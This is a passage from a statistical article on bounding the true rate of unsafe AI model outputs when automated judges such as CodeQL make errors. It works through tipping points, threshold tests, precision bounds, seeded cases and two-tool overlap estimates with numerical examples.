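The last row uses the one-sided limits from the previous formula. A tool's developer would naturally advertise a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false-alarm rate, but a reader who wants to bound an improvement also needs a maximum sensitivity and a minimum false-alarm rate.

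*Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) makes a similar distinction for economic policy studies. If misclassification does not depend on the quantities under study, an upper limit on its extent is enough to bound a policy's effect. For arbitrary errors, the paper uses several independent sources of data.

The pattern behind the −3 points is plausible. The tool would have to flag both safe and unsafe outputs more readily before the measure than after it, which could happen if the measure makes all of a model's outputs plainer.

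Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate often rise and fall together in this way, because a stricter rule flags more true cases and more false ones. Some combinations within the limits may then be impossible. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows for medical tests that ignoring such a link makes the range for prevalence wider than necessary. Suppose the analyser's two rates can only lie on the straight line from s = 0.30 and f = 0.08 to s = 0.40 and f = 0.12. J then lies between 0.22 and 0.28, and the range for stable errors narrows from 16–28 points to 18–23. The range for changing errors stays the same, because both of its extremes already lie on that line.

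All these ranges treat the flagged shares as exact. With 1,000 programs in each condition, the reported drop of 5 points has a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 8.3 points. Dividing the lower end by the largest J and the upper end by the smallest J widens the stable-error range to between 5 and 46 points.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also uses limits on error, but to stabilise a single estimate when there are few human labels. Its method finds the unsafe rate and error rates that best explain the data while keeping the error rates inside intervals calculated from the labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The method barely helps if the intervals are loose, and it biases the result if they are too tight. Because it outputs a single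 number, readers can't tell from the result how much it depends on the limits.

### Choosing what to limit

Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected to Manski and Molinari's assumption that 10% to 40% of people with negative tests are infected. This partly assumes the answer, because it implies that at least 10% of the people tested are infected even if every test comes back negative. If 10% of tests are positive, it also implies that the test's sensitivity is between 22% and 53%, far below the plausible values. Stoye instead limited sensitivity to between 70% and 95%, because those limits do not directly restrict the infection rate.

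An evaluator who assumes that 10% to 40% of unflagged outputs are unsafe makes the same mistake. The estimated unsafe rate then cannot fall below 10%, however good the safety measure is. The evaluator can avoid this by measuring the share on a random sample of the unflagged outputs being evaluated, but not by reusing the share from an earlier model.

### The tipping point

It can be easier to work backwards and ask how far the tool's errors would have to change to produce the whole reported improvement. If the true unsafe rate stayed at θ throughout, the two error terms from the earlier decomposition would make up the whole reported drop:

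p₀ − p₁ = (s₀ − s₁)θ + (f₀ − f₁)(1 − θ)

An analyser with sensitivity s = 0.34 and false-alarm rate f = 0.11 reports a rate of 20.2% for a model that writes vulnerable programs 40% of the time. After a safety measure, the reported rate is 15%. For a change in sensitivity alone to explain this drop, sensitivity must have fallen by 0.052/0.40, or 13 points, to 0.21. For a change in the false-alarm rate alone to explain it, that rate must have fallen by 0.052/0.60, or nearly 9 points, to about 0.02. If both rates fell, smaller changes in each are enough.

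| False-alarm rate after | Sensitivity after at which the true gain is zero |
|---|---|
| 11% | 21% |
| 9% | 24% |
| 7% | 27% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 2.3% | 34% |

For any false-alarm rate in the table, a sensitivity lower than the one beside it would mean that the code had become less safe.

Judging whether a 13-point fall in sensitivity is likely requires evidence from outside the calculation. Studies of CodeQL have put its sensitivity between about 0.10 and 0.80 on different code, so a fall of that size is plausible enough to check. Reviewers can check this by labelling about 100 unsafe programs from each version. If they find the same sensitivity in both, the 95% interval for the change extends about 13 points either way, which is just enough to rule out the fall as an explanation.

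In the equation above, the weights θ and 1 − θ add up to one, so the reported drop is a weighted average of the drops in the two error rates. At least one error rate must therefore have fallen by at least the reported drop, here 5.2 points. This holds for any θ, so a reader can apply it to any published result.

VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove a version for ratios, aimed at epidemiologists. The reported rate after the measure is 74% of the rate before. For the measure to have had no effect, either sensitivity or the false-alarm rate must have fallen to 74% of its earlier value or less. The theorem also applies when changes in the error rates explain only part of the drop. If the evaluator can show that neither error rate fell below 90% of its earlier value, the true unsafe rate is at most 0.74/0.90, or about 83%, of what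 it was. An initial rate of 40% would have fallen to 33% or lower.

The same question arises in clinical trials where a treatment affects how easily doctors can find the disease. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests* (Heng and Shaw, 2022) discusses a trial of the drug finasteride in 9,060 men. Doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in 18% of the men taking finasteride and 24% of those on placebo, but they found high-grade cancer in 6.4% of the finasteride group and 5.1% of the placebo group. Later studies suggested that misclassified diagnoses could explain the higher rate of high-grade cancer with finasteride.

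Heng and Shaw propose reporting a *warning accuracy*, the level of accuracy at or below which errors could overturn a trial's conclusion. For a safety evaluation with 1,000 outputs in each condition and reported rates of unsafe output of 20% before the safety measure and 15% after it, the warning accuracy is about 99%. The difference loses significance in an ordinary test of two proportions if 17 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong and all 17 are unsafe outputs that the tool missed after the measure. CodeQL was well below that level in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, where it was right on about 68% of programs. The warning accuracy assumes the worst case, in which every error favours the safety measure. If a tool doesn't reach it, errors could overturn the conclusion, and the tipping point then shows how the errors would have to change for that to happen.

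### Testing whether a rate is below a threshold

Some safety claims concern a ceiling instead of an improvement, for example that fewer than 10% of a model's programs are vulnerable. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test such claims with an imperfect judge. They convert the ceiling T into the rate the judge would report at that ceiling:

T′ = f + (s − f)T

They then lower T′ to allow for random variation in the judge's verdicts and in the measured error rates. The test certifies the model only if the reported rate is below the lowered value.

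Suppose CodeQL scores 10,000 programs, and its error rates were estimated from Firouzi and Ghafari's 421 vulnerable and 659 safe programs. A ceiling of 10% on vulnerable programs converts to a ceiling of 0.11 + 0.23 × 0.10, or 13.3%, on flagged programs. To keep the risk of certifying an unsafe model to about 5%, the formula lowers this to 11.4%. But CodeQL would flag about 11% of programs even if none were vulnerable, so a model that wrote only safe programs would fail the test more than a third of the time.

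Almost all of this difficulty comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. If both error rates were known exactly, the cut-off would be 12.7%, and a perfectly safe model would nearly always pass. Feng and colleagues call the difference the oracle gap. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and replies from a chat model, a test with known error rates outperformed every practical method. Their own test beat using human labels alone only when the judge was good enough, and prediction-powered methods usually did better than either.

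The 5% risk is approximate, especially when there are very few labels or failures are rare. The test also treats human labels as correct, and the researchers say that extending it to contested safety judgements is an open problem.

When the error rates have limits instead of estimates, the rule is simpler and stricter, because the upper limit on θ must be below the ceiling for every pair of error rates within those limits. If s is at least 0.30, f is at least 0.08 and the ceiling is 10%, the reported rate must be below 0.08 + 0.22 × 0.10, or 10.2%. In the worked example, the 15% reported after the safety measure supports only the claim that fewer than 32% of programs are vulnerable.

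### Precision as a lower limit

Evaluators often have evidence about one kind of error only. If reviewers have checked a random sample of flagged outputs, they know the tool's precision, and

θ ≥ precision × p

since the correctly flagged outputs are all unsafe, whatever the tool missed. If CodeQL flags 20% of programs and 67% of its flags are right, at least 13% of the programs are vulnerable. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers found 39%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that no better lower limit is possible from precision and the reported rate alone.

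The corrected attack success rates in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are lower limits of this kind, so an attack with a lower corrected rate than another may still succeed more often if the judge missed more of its successes.

The precision has to come from the same outputs as the flag rate. Suppose a safety measure removes every vulnerability, but CodeQL still flags 11% of the programs by mistake. Multiplying that 11% by the old precision of 67% would give a "minimum" unsafe rate of about 7%, even though the true rate is zero.

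To show that safety improved, an evaluator needs a lower limit on the original model's rate of unsafe outputs and an upper limit on the new model's rate. The upper limit requires labels for unflagged outputs. Two lower limits are not enough, because they do not bound the difference between the rates.

### Seeded cases as a limit on sensitivity

An evaluator can also plant known unsafe outputs among the real ones and count how many the tool flags. If planted cases are easier to find than real ones, as the injected bugs in SATE VI were on average, the recall r on planted cases is an upper limit on s. Replacing s with r in the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

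θ ≥ (p − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the tool flags 60% of planted vulnerabilities and 20% of the model's programs, and its false positive rate, f, is 0.11. Then at least (0.20 − 0.11)/(0.60 − 0.11), or 18%, of the programs are vulnerable. Without the planted cases, the detection rate, s, could be as high as 1, and the lower bound would be only 10%. If f is uncertain, the evaluator should use its highest plausible value, which gives the lowest bound.

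There is no matching upper limit on the number of unsafe programs, because real sensitivity could be far below 60%, and the lower it is, the more unsafe programs the analyser missed. Seeding can therefore show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

Recall on planted cases is more useful for bounding improvements, provided the error rates are stable. J can't exceed r − f, so the true drop is at least (p₀ − p₁)/(r − f). A reported fall from 20% to 15% then means a true fall of at least 0.05/0.49, or about 10 percentage points. If the error rates may have changed, recall on planted cases can't even establish whether the true rate fell.

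The recall on planted cases is an estimate. If the 60% came from 100 cases, the true figure could be about 68%, which lowers the limit on the unsafe rate from 18% to 16%. The assumption that planted cases are easier can also be wrong. DevSkim, one of the eight Python tools compared earlier, found a larger share of real vulnerabilities than of synthetic ones.

### Estimating misses from two tools' overlap

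Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Few recaptures suggest a large population. With two analysers in place of the two catches, the estimated number of unsafe outputs is

N = n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each tool finds and m is the number that both find. The formula assumes that finding an output with one tool doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it.

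Two sets of code with known flaws show what happens when tools find the same ones.

| | Found by first tool | Found by second tool | Found by both | Estimated total | Known total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireshark, Tools C and H | 17 | 12 | 8 | 26 | 75 |
| GPT-4o programs, CodeQL and Semgrep | 143 | 227 | 126 | 258 | 421 |

Both estimates are far too low. For the GPT-4o programs, the two tools had together found 244 vulnerable programs, so the method added only 14 of the 177 that both had missed. When tools tend to miss the same vulnerabilities, the estimate is best read as a lower limit. But if one tool specialises in memory errors and the other in injection flaws, they will seldom agree, and the estimate will be too high.

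The counts must also exclude false alarms. Including false alarms, CodeQL flagged 214 programs, Semgrep flagged 437, and both flagged 166. With these counts, the formula gives 563 vulnerable programs, which is too high.

### What a reader needs in order to compute bounds

A reader who has only the two reported rates can't bound the improvement. The table lists what a reader can infer from each further piece of information, if the evaluator publishes it separately for each model version.

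| Published figure | What a reader can compute |
|---|---|
| Number of outputs scored, number flagged, and outputs per task | The chance error in each reported rate |
| Labels for a random sample of flagged outputs | Precision and a lower limit on the unsafe rate |
| Labels for a random sample of unflagged outputs | An upper limit on the unsafe rate |
| Both sets of labels | Sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and a direct estimate of the improvement |
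| Results on planted cases | An upper limit on sensitivity, if the cases are easier than real ones |
| Every tool's verdict on every output | The overlap between tools and limits from each tool separately |

The evaluator should report counts in a two-by-two table of verdicts against labels and explain how they chose the sample. Fiedler's reporting checklist likewise includes both error rates with confidence intervals. If the error rates come from other code or another model, the evaluator should name the source and give the range they consider plausible for the new outputs.

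Evaluators sometimes store only totals, although keeping each tool's verdicts takes almost no extra effort. In the toxicity data, GPT-4 was much more accurate than Claude 2, and bounds based on GPT-4's verdicts put the toxic rate between 49.7% and 70.7%. Using only the number of models that flagged each response widened the range to between 34.8% and 73.1%. For a further 28,194 responses, only these vote counts were available, and Chen, Rambachan and Tamer could say only that at least 55% were toxic.
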